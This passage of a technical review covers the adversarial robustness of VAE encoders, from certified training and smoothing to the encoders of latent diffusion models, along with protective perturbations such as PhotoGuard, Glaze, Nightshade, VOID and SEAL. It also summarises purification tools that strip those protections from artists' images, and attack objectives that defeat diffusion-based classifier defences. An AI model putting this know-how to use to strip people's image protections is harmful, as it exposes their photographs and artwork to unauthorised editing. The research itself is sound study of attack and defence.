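The attribute attack on faces can reach a perturbation length of 11.1 by changing every pixel value by 0.1. To guarantee that it moves a noise-free reconstruction by less than 15, which is under half the distance between two people, ab must be at most about 1.35. This leaves a narrow window between 0.7 and 1.35. The useful range that Barrett and colleagues found for digits corresponds to an ab of about 6 to 25, even after the correction for the sigmoid. Their guaranteed margin of 0.22 is only a fiftieth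 of the attribute attack's 11.1.

Even an ideal encoder would leave attribute classifiers vulnerable. Given the distances estimated earlier for photographs and codes, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 1/3, so the attribute attack could move a code by up to 3.7 units. That is too little to reach another person's code, 11 units away, but enough to cross the baldness threshold at 2.

An upper limit on stretching also cannot ensure that codes stay distinct. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) adds a lower limit, so the mapping can neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a factor κ. A separate term in the training objective discourages the encoder from giving different inputs the same code. The method applies the two-sided limit to the decoder, because a function satisfies it exactly when its inverse does. The limit then also holds for the encoder on images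 that the decoder can produce, but an attacker's perturbation usually takes the photograph outside that set, where a limit on the decoder does not constrain the encoder.

### Penalising the slope instead

A training penalty is easier to add than a hard limit. *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* (Sun, Chen and Huang, 2020) adds the squared length of a gradient to the usual VAE loss. The gradient measures how much the reconstruction loss changes when the input pixels change. Calculating it takes one backward pass through the network and training on it takes another, which is why the method is called double backpropagation.

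The table shows their results before and after adding the penalty. The areas are the measure of resistance that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, multiplied by 100. A larger area means more resistance. The column headings in the published tables are reversed, so the order here follows the text.

| Model and dataset | Gradient size | Area, attack on code | Area, attack on output | Reconstruction loss |
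|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, MNIST | 9.5 → 0.05 | 30 → 55 | 28 → 45 | 0.238 → 0.319 |
| VAE, CelebA | 133 → 7.5 | 33 → 43 | 24 → 37 | 2.771 → 2.796 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, CelebA | 653 → 2.7 | 86 → 87 | 20 → 32 | 2.612 → 2.561 |
| DRAW, 16 steps with attention, CelebA | 1,061 → 14 | 93 → 95 | 23 → 31 | 1.875 → 1.813 |

The penalty increased resistance to attacks in every case, and it hardly affected the reconstructions of faces. But the gradient shrank far more than the resistance grew. For DRAW without attention, the gradient fell by a factor of about 245, while the area for attacks on the output rose from 20 to 32.

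The form of the penalty helps explain this. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is

2(J − I)ᵀ(x′ − x)

where x′ is the reconstruction and J contains the slopes of the whole autoencoder. The penalty therefore acts on the slopes only through the current reconstruction error, x′ − x. If an image is rebuilt perfectly, the penalty is zero however steep the model is around it. It also applies only at the training images, so the model can become steep a short distance away.

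Shrinking gradients can also weaken the attacks used to test the method, making a model look more robust than it is, which is the problem GRILL was designed to expose. Sun and colleagues have some evidence that the improvement is real. To make a penalised model's reconstruction look like the target, they had to make the input look like the target too, whereas adding noise to the input was enough for ordinary models.

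Their classifier results need more caution. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the codes of each class and assigned each image to the class whose mixture gave its code the highest probability. PGD lowered the accuracy only from 95.3% to 93.6% on MNIST, and from 83.8% to 72.6% on house numbers. But when such a classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class, its output barely changes with the input, so PGD has little gradient to follow and may understate the classifier's vulnerability.

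### Certificates without a Lipschitz limit

Later work certifies a VAE by tracking what a perturbation can do to it, without capping how steep its layers may be. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, call their method CIVET. It works with the maximum norm and lets the noise vary between images. For each training image, it proceeds as follows:

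1. Replace every pixel value with the interval of values the attacker could give it, and pass these intervals through the encoder. The result is a range for each entry of μ and σ.
2. Find a box in the latent space that contains, say, 95% of the draws from every Gaussian within those ranges. If μ can lie between 0 and 1 and σ between 1 and 2, the box runs from −3.54 to 4.54.
3. Pass the box through the decoder in the same way to obtain an upper limit on the reconstruction error.
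4. Adjust both networks to lower that limit.

In practice, CIVET uses three boxes, covering 65%, 80% and 95% of the draws, because a single large box makes the limit too loose. The table compares four VAEs on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.03). The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000. The attack column gives the worse result from two attacks, one on the code and one on the output.

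| Training method | Error without attack | Error under attack | Guaranteed limit | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1 | 80.1 | 209.8 | 45 |
| With PGD-altered images | 4.3 | 17.3 | 76.0 | 68 |
| Lipschitz limits | 11.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 73 |
| CIVET | 6.2 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 296 |

Training on altered images looks better than Lipschitz limits when models are tested only with attacks, but it gives weaker guarantees. The true worst case for the model trained on altered images lies between 17.3 and 76.0, and only a better attack or a better proof could narrow that range.

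For the Lipschitz VAE, the guaranteed upper limit on the error is only slightly above the error that the attacks achieved. Xu and colleagues calculated this limit with a separate verification program for random networks, not with Barrett and colleagues' formula. The earlier guarantees therefore seem to be loose largely because of the formula, and a Lipschitz VAE may be safer than the formula can prove.

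CIVET did better than the Lipschitz limits in most comparisons, but not on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where its guaranteed limit was 50.7 and the Lipschitz VAE's was 48.6. The tests also somewhat favoured CIVET, because Barrett and colleagues designed their method for Euclidean perturbations and reported results only for fully connected networks. With a single box, CIVET took 86 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, and its guarantee of 21.9 was still better than the Lipschitz VAE's.

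A guarantee like this could rule out a complete change of identity. If a face model had the same limit of 0.0153, its reconstruction would stay within 13.7 of the original photograph, well below the distance of 33 between two people. But the guarantee was for CIFAR-10 images, which have only a quarter as many pixels as the face in the running example, and the radius was less than a third of the one in the attribute attack.

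An existing autoencoder can also gain a certificate without certified training. In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) add random noise to 10,000 copies of the input, run the network on each, and return an output near the middle of the results. They then use up to a million more noisy copies to find the radius of a ball around that output that contains nearly all the results. A large enough ball still contains more than half of the results after any perturbation of the chosen length, so the returned output can move by at most a fixed multiple of the ball's radius.

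They certified autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for perturbations of length up to 1. Certifying each image took one to three minutes, and the guarantee holds with 99% probability. They also applied the method to CelebA photographs, but there they certified the box that a face detector draws around a face, which gives the face's location but not the person's identity.

None of these certificates covers the label a classifier assigns to the code. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) covers this case for pretrained encoders. It models the codes as a mixture of Gaussians, calculates how far a code can move before the classifier's answer changes, and divides that distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. For a code 2 units from the baldness threshold and a constant of 1/3, the safe perturbation would have length 6, or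 about 0.05 per pixel value in a 64 × 64 face. The calculation is sound only if the constant is a true upper limit throughout the region, and measuring slopes at a few points cannot establish that.

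## Encoders in latent diffusion models, 2023 to 2026

The best-known VAE encoders today belong to latent diffusion models, the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion and FLUX. These models generate compressed codes instead of pixels, which takes much less computation. In training, the encoder compresses each image into a code, the training procedure adds random noise to the code, and a separate network, the denoiser, learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the denoiser starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps while following a text prompt, and the decoder then turns the result into an image.

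A latent diffusion model uses its encoder when a user supplies a photograph, but not when it generates a picture from text alone. In editing, the software encodes the photograph, adds some noise to the result, and has the denoiser remove the noise under a new prompt. In personalisation, a user trains the model further on a few photographs of one person, often with the DreamBooth method, until it can depict that person in new scenes.

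### A grid of codes with almost no noise

The encoder in the first versions of Stable Diffusion turns a photograph of 512 × 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values, into a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each, or 16,384 numbers. Each cell mainly describes the matching part of the photograph, so a person's identity is spread over many cells.

The training objective also differs from the ELBO of the small face models. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists its parts. The reconstruction term combines the usual pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the input and its reconstruction. An adversarial loss rewards reconstructions that a second network cannot tell from real images. The objective still includes the divergence from the prior, but with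 a tiny weight β. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a typical value. An encoder trained with this weight in that paper had an average variance σ² of about 10⁻⁸, so its σ was about 0.0001.

The argument about gaps between the training images also applies to these encoders, because their objective depends only on the encoder's output for training images, no matter how many ordinary photographs the training set contains.

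The argument for a smooth decoder does not apply here, because it relied on the encoder's noise. With σ at 0.0001 and 16,384 entries in the code, two random draws for the same photograph lie only about 0.02 apart, so training the decoder to treat them alike barely constrains how it responds to larger changes. The pull towards the prior is also so weak that the distance between two draws from a standard Gaussian is no longer a useful estimate of the distance between two people's codes.

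### Evidence that the encoder is the weak component

Early attacks on latent diffusion models tried to increase the denoiser's error. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that these attacks worked mostly by disturbing the encoder. They had three kinds of evidence. After they normalised both spaces, the largest change to a code entry could be ten times the largest change to a pixel. When they decoded the altered codes without running the denoiser, they saw the same blurring and coloured patterns as in the edited pictures. Finally, when they used PGD to alter the code itself, with a radius nearly ten times that used for pixels, the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well.

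Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for personalisation in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. The ordinary attack alters the photographs with PGD and can use the encoder's gradients. They instead used PGD to alter the codes, and trained DreamBooth on those codes without running the encoder. The altered codes decoded to pictures with an unexpected change of style, and the personalised model produced much the same pictures, with little further damage. The researchers concluded that attacks are much weaker without the encoder's gradients.

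The experiment was small, they judged the results by eye, and a radius for codes is hard to compare with a radius for pixels. Both studies also compare the encoder with the denoiser and provide little evidence about the decoder, which could still be steep.

*CAT* (2025) compares the codes of clean faces with those of faces altered by nine different attacks at a radius of 16/255, and finds that all nine distort the code.

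### Perturbations as protection

Many of these methods are meant to protect photographs. The owner perturbs a photograph before publishing it, hoping that anyone who later edits it or trains a model on it gets a useless result. The person who runs PGD is therefore the defender, and the adversary is whoever wants to use the photograph.

PhotoGuard, one of the first such tools, uses the latent attack of 2016 almost unchanged, with a fixed radius and an unrelated target picture, such as a plain grey image. A second version runs the whole editing process in every step of the search, which takes far more computation. Mist combines the latent attack with one that increases the denoiser's error. Glaze, which protects artists' styles, makes a copy of an artwork in a different style and moves the original's features towards those of the copy, with a limit on the visible change. A model trained on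 the altered artworks learns a mixture of the two styles.

All three need an encoder that responds strongly to small changes, but they don't need to produce a convincing picture of something else, so their task is easier than turning one face into another. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 24 protection methods moved the codes in Stable Diffusion v1.5. The altered codes remained much more similar to those of the original images than to the intended targets. Their average cosine similarity to the originals was about 0.65, where 1 means the same direction. Qiu and colleagues argue that the denoiser can therefore treat the perturbation as noise and recover the original subject.

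### Attacking the variance

VOID, published in June 2026, makes the code random instead of moving it towards a target. It searches for a perturbation that maximizes the sum of the encoder's σ values. A second term weakens the signal that makes the denoiser follow the prompt. It also confines the changes to the half of the image where people are least likely to notice them.

According to *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 method called PID disturbed both the mean and the variance, and a 2025 method, *Variance as a Catalyst*, was designed to increase the variance.

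Qiu and colleagues chose this target after estimating Lipschitz constants for five encoders from the Stable Diffusion family. The estimates were between 0.63 and 0.88 for the mean and between 3.9 and 12.8 for the variance output. The constants below 1 for the mean can be reconciled with the tenfold change that Xue and colleagues reported if the constants refer to Euclidean length, because Xue and colleagues used the maximum norm.

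Suppose one code entry depends equally on the 192 colour values of an 8 × 8 patch and has a Euclidean constant of 0.78. Its slope for each value is then 0.78/√192, or about 0.056. These small effects add up, as they did in the attribute attack on faces, so changing all 192 values by 0.03 in the right direction moves the entry by about 0.32, nearly 11 times the change to any one value.

The ratio between the two constants is a less reliable guide to the damage an attack can do, because the mean and the variance have different natural scales. The small size of σ in normal use may matter more. Encoders commonly output the logarithm of σ², so raising that output from about −18 to 0 raises σ² from 10⁻⁸ to 1, and a code that had almost no noise becomes very noisy. The weak penalty for departing from the prior barely constrains σ at the training images, and nothing constrains it between them.

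In Camuto and colleagues' experiments on small VAEs, attacks through the mean did more harm than attacks through the variance. Latent diffusion encoders seem to behave differently. At a radius of 8/255, VOID raised the average FID across five datasets and six editing or personalisation methods to 365, compared with 113 for the strongest earlier protection. A higher FID here means more damage to the images an adversary produces. In a separate test of VOID's components, the variance term alone reached 366 and the complete method 344, so most of the damage came from the encoder. The other components mainly made the perturbation harder to see or helped it work on other models.

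VOID was weaker on models less similar to the one used in the search. On two FLUX models, FID was 105 and 87, and the outputs had distorted colours and shapes instead of pure noise.

Qiu and colleagues also tested adversaries who try to remove the protection. The most effective countermeasure, DiffShortcut, reduced the FID for one editing method from 299 to 113. In another test, the adversary retrained the whole editing system, including the encoder, to reproduce the protected picture. The retraining took over two hours and 79 GB of memory on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the results were still badly blurred.

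One version of that test added a penalty that pulled the encoder's distribution towards a standard Gaussian, to undo the rise in variance. But a standard Gaussian has σ = 1, and these encoders normally have σ close to zero, so a penalty that pulled σ back to its usual value would be a stronger test. An adversary could also skip the random draw and use μ as the code. Li and colleagues note that training a diffusion model on μ or on a random draw is almost equivalent for ordinary images, so the adversary would lose little by doing this. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of countermeasures does not include this approach. The approach would fail if the perturbation also damaged μ, which is possible because the mean and variance outputs share most of the encoder's layers.

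SEAL (Yang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest attack of this kind. It also maximises the total variance, but changes only 5% of the pixels, or 13,107 positions in a 512 × 512 photograph, each by up to 0.05. SEAL searches for the best positions as well as the best changes, and the protection almost disappeared when the positions were chosen at random. It also penalises clustering in conspicuous places, because without this penalty the chosen pixels gathered around the eyes and nose. The search needs only the encoder, so protecting four photographs takes about 70 seconds. JPEG compression, blurring or resizing removes most of the perturbation, and SEAL has no effect on personalisation tools that don't use the VAE encoder to learn a face.

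### SRL-VAE

In April 2025, Lee, Kim and colleagues proposed the Smooth Robust Latent VAE (SRL-VAE), which retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder to resist perturbations. They describe it as the first adversarial training method designed for VAEs, although the Smooth Encoder of 2020 had already used PGD to train one. Their contribution is a way to make the encoder robust without replacing the rest of a large image generator. The denoiser has learned to work with the original encoder's codes, so a new encoder must give clean images nearly the same codes.

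Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a clean image x and run 10 steps of PGD to find a perturbation δ that makes the decoder's output differ as much as possible from x. The measure of difference combines squared pixel error with the perceptual loss, and no pixel value may change by more than 8/255.
2. Encode and decode the altered image, and measure how far the result is from the clean image.
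3. Encode the clean image with both the new encoder and a saved copy of the original, and measure the difference between their outputs.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce both quantities. The decoder stays frozen.

The measure in step 3 is the originality loss:

‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖log σ² − log σ₀²‖²

where μ₀ and σ₀ come from the original encoder. The new encoder thus has to keep clean codes in place while making altered images decode to the clean picture. The Smooth Encoder penalised the distance between the two codes directly. SRL-VAE penalises only those movements that change the decoded picture, so the code can still move in directions that the decoder ignores.

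Lee, Kim and colleagues made a single pass through 100,000 images at 256 × 256 pixels, using 20 images in each of 5,000 steps. This took about seven hours on four graphics cards, far less than training a new image generator takes.

### Better reconstructions and easier editing

On the COCO collection of everyday photographs, the FID between the originals and their reconstructions fell from 8.79 to 7.92. Squared pixel error fell by about a sixth, while the perceptual loss rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Lee, Kim and colleagues take these results as evidence that adversarial training can improve a generative model's quality as well as its robustness. But they do not compare SRL-VAE with an encoder trained for the same length of time on clean images alone, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. The originality loss was clearly necessary, since FID rose to 15.46 without it.

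They then tested the encoder's robustness on protected images. They edited 100 photographs with Stable Diffusion v1.5, once in their original form and once with each type of protection, and compared the edits of the protected photographs with those of the originals. The table gives the FID between the two sets of edits and a similarity score from CLIP, a network that compares the content of images. A lower FID or a higher similarity means the protection had less effect.

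| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | Similarity, original encoder | Similarity, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, radius 16/255 | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist, radius 8/255 | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze, strongest setting | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

SRL-VAE did well against PhotoGuard even at twice the radius used in training. The Smooth Encoder had failed when the attack radius doubled, but that attack targeted the Smooth Encoder itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues report no such adaptive attack, which would run PGD on the gradients of the finished SRL-VAE encoder. Their results show that existing protective perturbations lose most of their effect when the encoder changes, but not how small a perturbation would break the new encoder.

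The other evidence of smoothness has the same gap, because it relies on random changes to the image, which are a much weaker test than PGD. Lee, Kim and colleagues plotted how the code moves when an image changes along two random directions, and how codes scatter when Gaussian noise is added to the pixels. SRL-VAE looks smoother in both plots.

Reconstructions of PhotoGuard images had an FID of 109.5 with the original encoder and 28.5 with the encoder trained at the chosen originality loss weight of 0.01. Lowering the weight to 0.001 reduced the FID to 19.9, but weakened the constraint that keeps the encoder's codes close to those the denoiser expects.

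### Who benefits from a smoother encoder

SRL-VAE also withstood Nightshade, a tool that alters images so that a model trained on them learns false associations. For example, a model trained on altered pictures of cakes draws a car when asked for a cake. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained models on 10,000 images, some of them altered, and averaged the results over eight pairs of concepts. The attack succeeded against the original encoder even when only a small share of the images was altered, but its success rate stayed low with SRL-VAE.

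They call Nightshade a malicious attack, while Qiu and colleagues count it among the defences that protect people's images from unauthorised use. A company that trains an image generator sees altered pictures as sabotage and a smoother encoder as a safeguard, but the same encoder is also a way around the protection that artists rely on from Glaze or Nightshade. Smoothing the encoder counters malicious and protective perturbations alike, because both work by making it return misleading codes.

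The artist is at a disadvantage because a published image carries a fixed perturbation, while the person who downloads it can choose any encoder, including one released later. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, built two tools that exploit this, using only public images and no knowledge of the protection. VAE-Trans keeps the decoder fixed and retrains the encoder to give altered images the codes of clean ones. EditorClean uses a generator with a different architecture to redraw the picture. Across 2,100 editing tasks and six protection methods, EditorClean reduced the FID of the edits by about 50% to 70%, compared with editing the protected images directly. The user can then edit the cleaned picture freely with any model.

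Newer image editors make it harder for the defender to choose which encoder to target. The multimodal models studied in *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (2026) use a VAE encoder alongside a vision transformer, a second type of image encoder. The paper's protection method assumes access to the editor's encoders or to similar ones.

VOID was designed for protection, but Qiu and colleagues also used its objectives to attack image classifiers that first pass their inputs through a latent diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. Two such systems kept an accuracy of about 74% under a standard set of strong attacks. VOID's objectives reduced it to about 0.1% at a radius of only 4/255.

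### A tolerant decoder is a different property

Much recent work on the latent spaces of diffusion models uses "smooth" and "robust" to describe the decoder. A denoiser never produces a perfectly clean code, so the decoder must tolerate small errors. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) defines latent smoothness as the requirement that a small change in the code should not drastically change the decoder's output. A decoder can meet this requirement even when the encoder maps two nearly identical photographs to distant codes.

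Li and colleagues attribute the decoder's intolerance of noise to training with almost none. As in the earlier calculation for small VAEs, noise with standard deviation σ in the code adds about σ² · T to the squared reconstruction error, where T is the sum of the decoder's squared slopes. Training therefore reduces σ, and a divergence term with weight 10⁻⁶ is too weak to prevent this.

Their remedy, the variance expansion loss, replaces the divergence term with λ/σ², which grows rapidly as σ approaches zero. Setting the derivative of the total with respect to σ to zero gives

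σ⁴ = λ / T

With λ = 0.1, σ settles at about 0.32 where T is 10 and at 0.1 where T is 1,000, so the encoder adds less noise where the decoder is more sensitive. The table compares this loss with the usual divergence term at different weights. Lower FID is better in both columns.

| Training | Variance σ² | FID, reconstructions | FID, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, β = 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.39 | 23.12 |
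| Divergence, β = 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.44 | 22.87 |
| Divergence, β = 1 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 23.18 |
| Divergence, β = 8 | 0.94 | 2.36 | 27.54 |
| Variance expansion loss | 0.06 | 0.46 | 18.90 |

The new loss improved the generated images but slightly reduced reconstruction quality. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way their loss adapts σ to the decoder's sensitivity. More noise alone does not explain it, since β = 1 produced about the same variance without the same improvement.

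None of this measures how the encoder responds to an altered photograph. The new loss might even make the encoder steeper, because the model can keep images distinguishable under more noise by moving the means of their codes further apart. Li and colleagues had to add a penalty because the codes tended to grow. A more tolerant decoder would help against attacks that move the code slightly, but it could not correct a code that has moved to another image's position.

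### Whether a face comes out as somebody else

None of these experiments makes a latent diffusion encoder and decoder turn an almost unchanged photograph into a convincing picture of a particular other person. Most protective methods are designed to produce a ruined picture, and VOID's outputs are mostly noise. The results closest to a change of identity come from tests of whether the original person is still recognisable.

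In *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimise a perturbation through both the encoder and the decoder. Their method, FaceLock, maximises the difference between the decoded face and the original, as measured by a face-recognition network, and adds a second term for differences in general visual features. In one example, they asked an editing model to dress a man in a police uniform. The edited face's similarity to the original photograph was 0.972 without protection and 0.093 with FaceLock, and the protected face looked different after editing.

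An intermediate version of the attack optimised only the face-recognition score. It reduced the similarity to 0.273, but the result still resembled the man to a human observer. Part of the reduction came from exploiting errors in the recognition network rather than from changing the face. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a new identity when the attack has optimised that score, and a fair test needs a different recognition network or human judges.

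SEAL's results are another indirect hint. Yang, Li and colleagues personalised Stable Diffusion v2.1 on protected photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, and generated new pictures of each person. A face detector found a face in 7% of the pictures made with a simple prompt and 62% of those made with a portrait prompt. With the portrait prompt, the average similarity to the real person was 0.10, compared with 0.47 without protection. Many of these pictures therefore contained a face that the network did not recognise as the protected person. But the generator can draw faces without any photograph, so the new face need not come from where the encoder put the code.

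*DeContext as Defense* (2025) comes closer to seeking a different identity. It alters photographs given to FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, and aims for outputs that stay realistic but lose the person's identity. Its identity score measures distance from the original face, so it does not show whether the new face belongs to anyone else.

Reaching a chosen identity is probably harder in these models than in the small VAEs. If photographs of two people differ by 0.3 in a typical pixel value, a perturbation of 8/255 covers about a tenth of the distance between them. The encoder would have to stretch that perturbation about ten times as much as it stretches the difference between the two photographs. In the attribute attack on small faces, with a radius of 0.1, a factor of three was enough. The attacker would also have to change many cells of the grid consistently, so that the decoder produces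 one coherent face. The direct test would be a latent attack with another person's photograph as the target, scored by a face-recognition network not used in the search.
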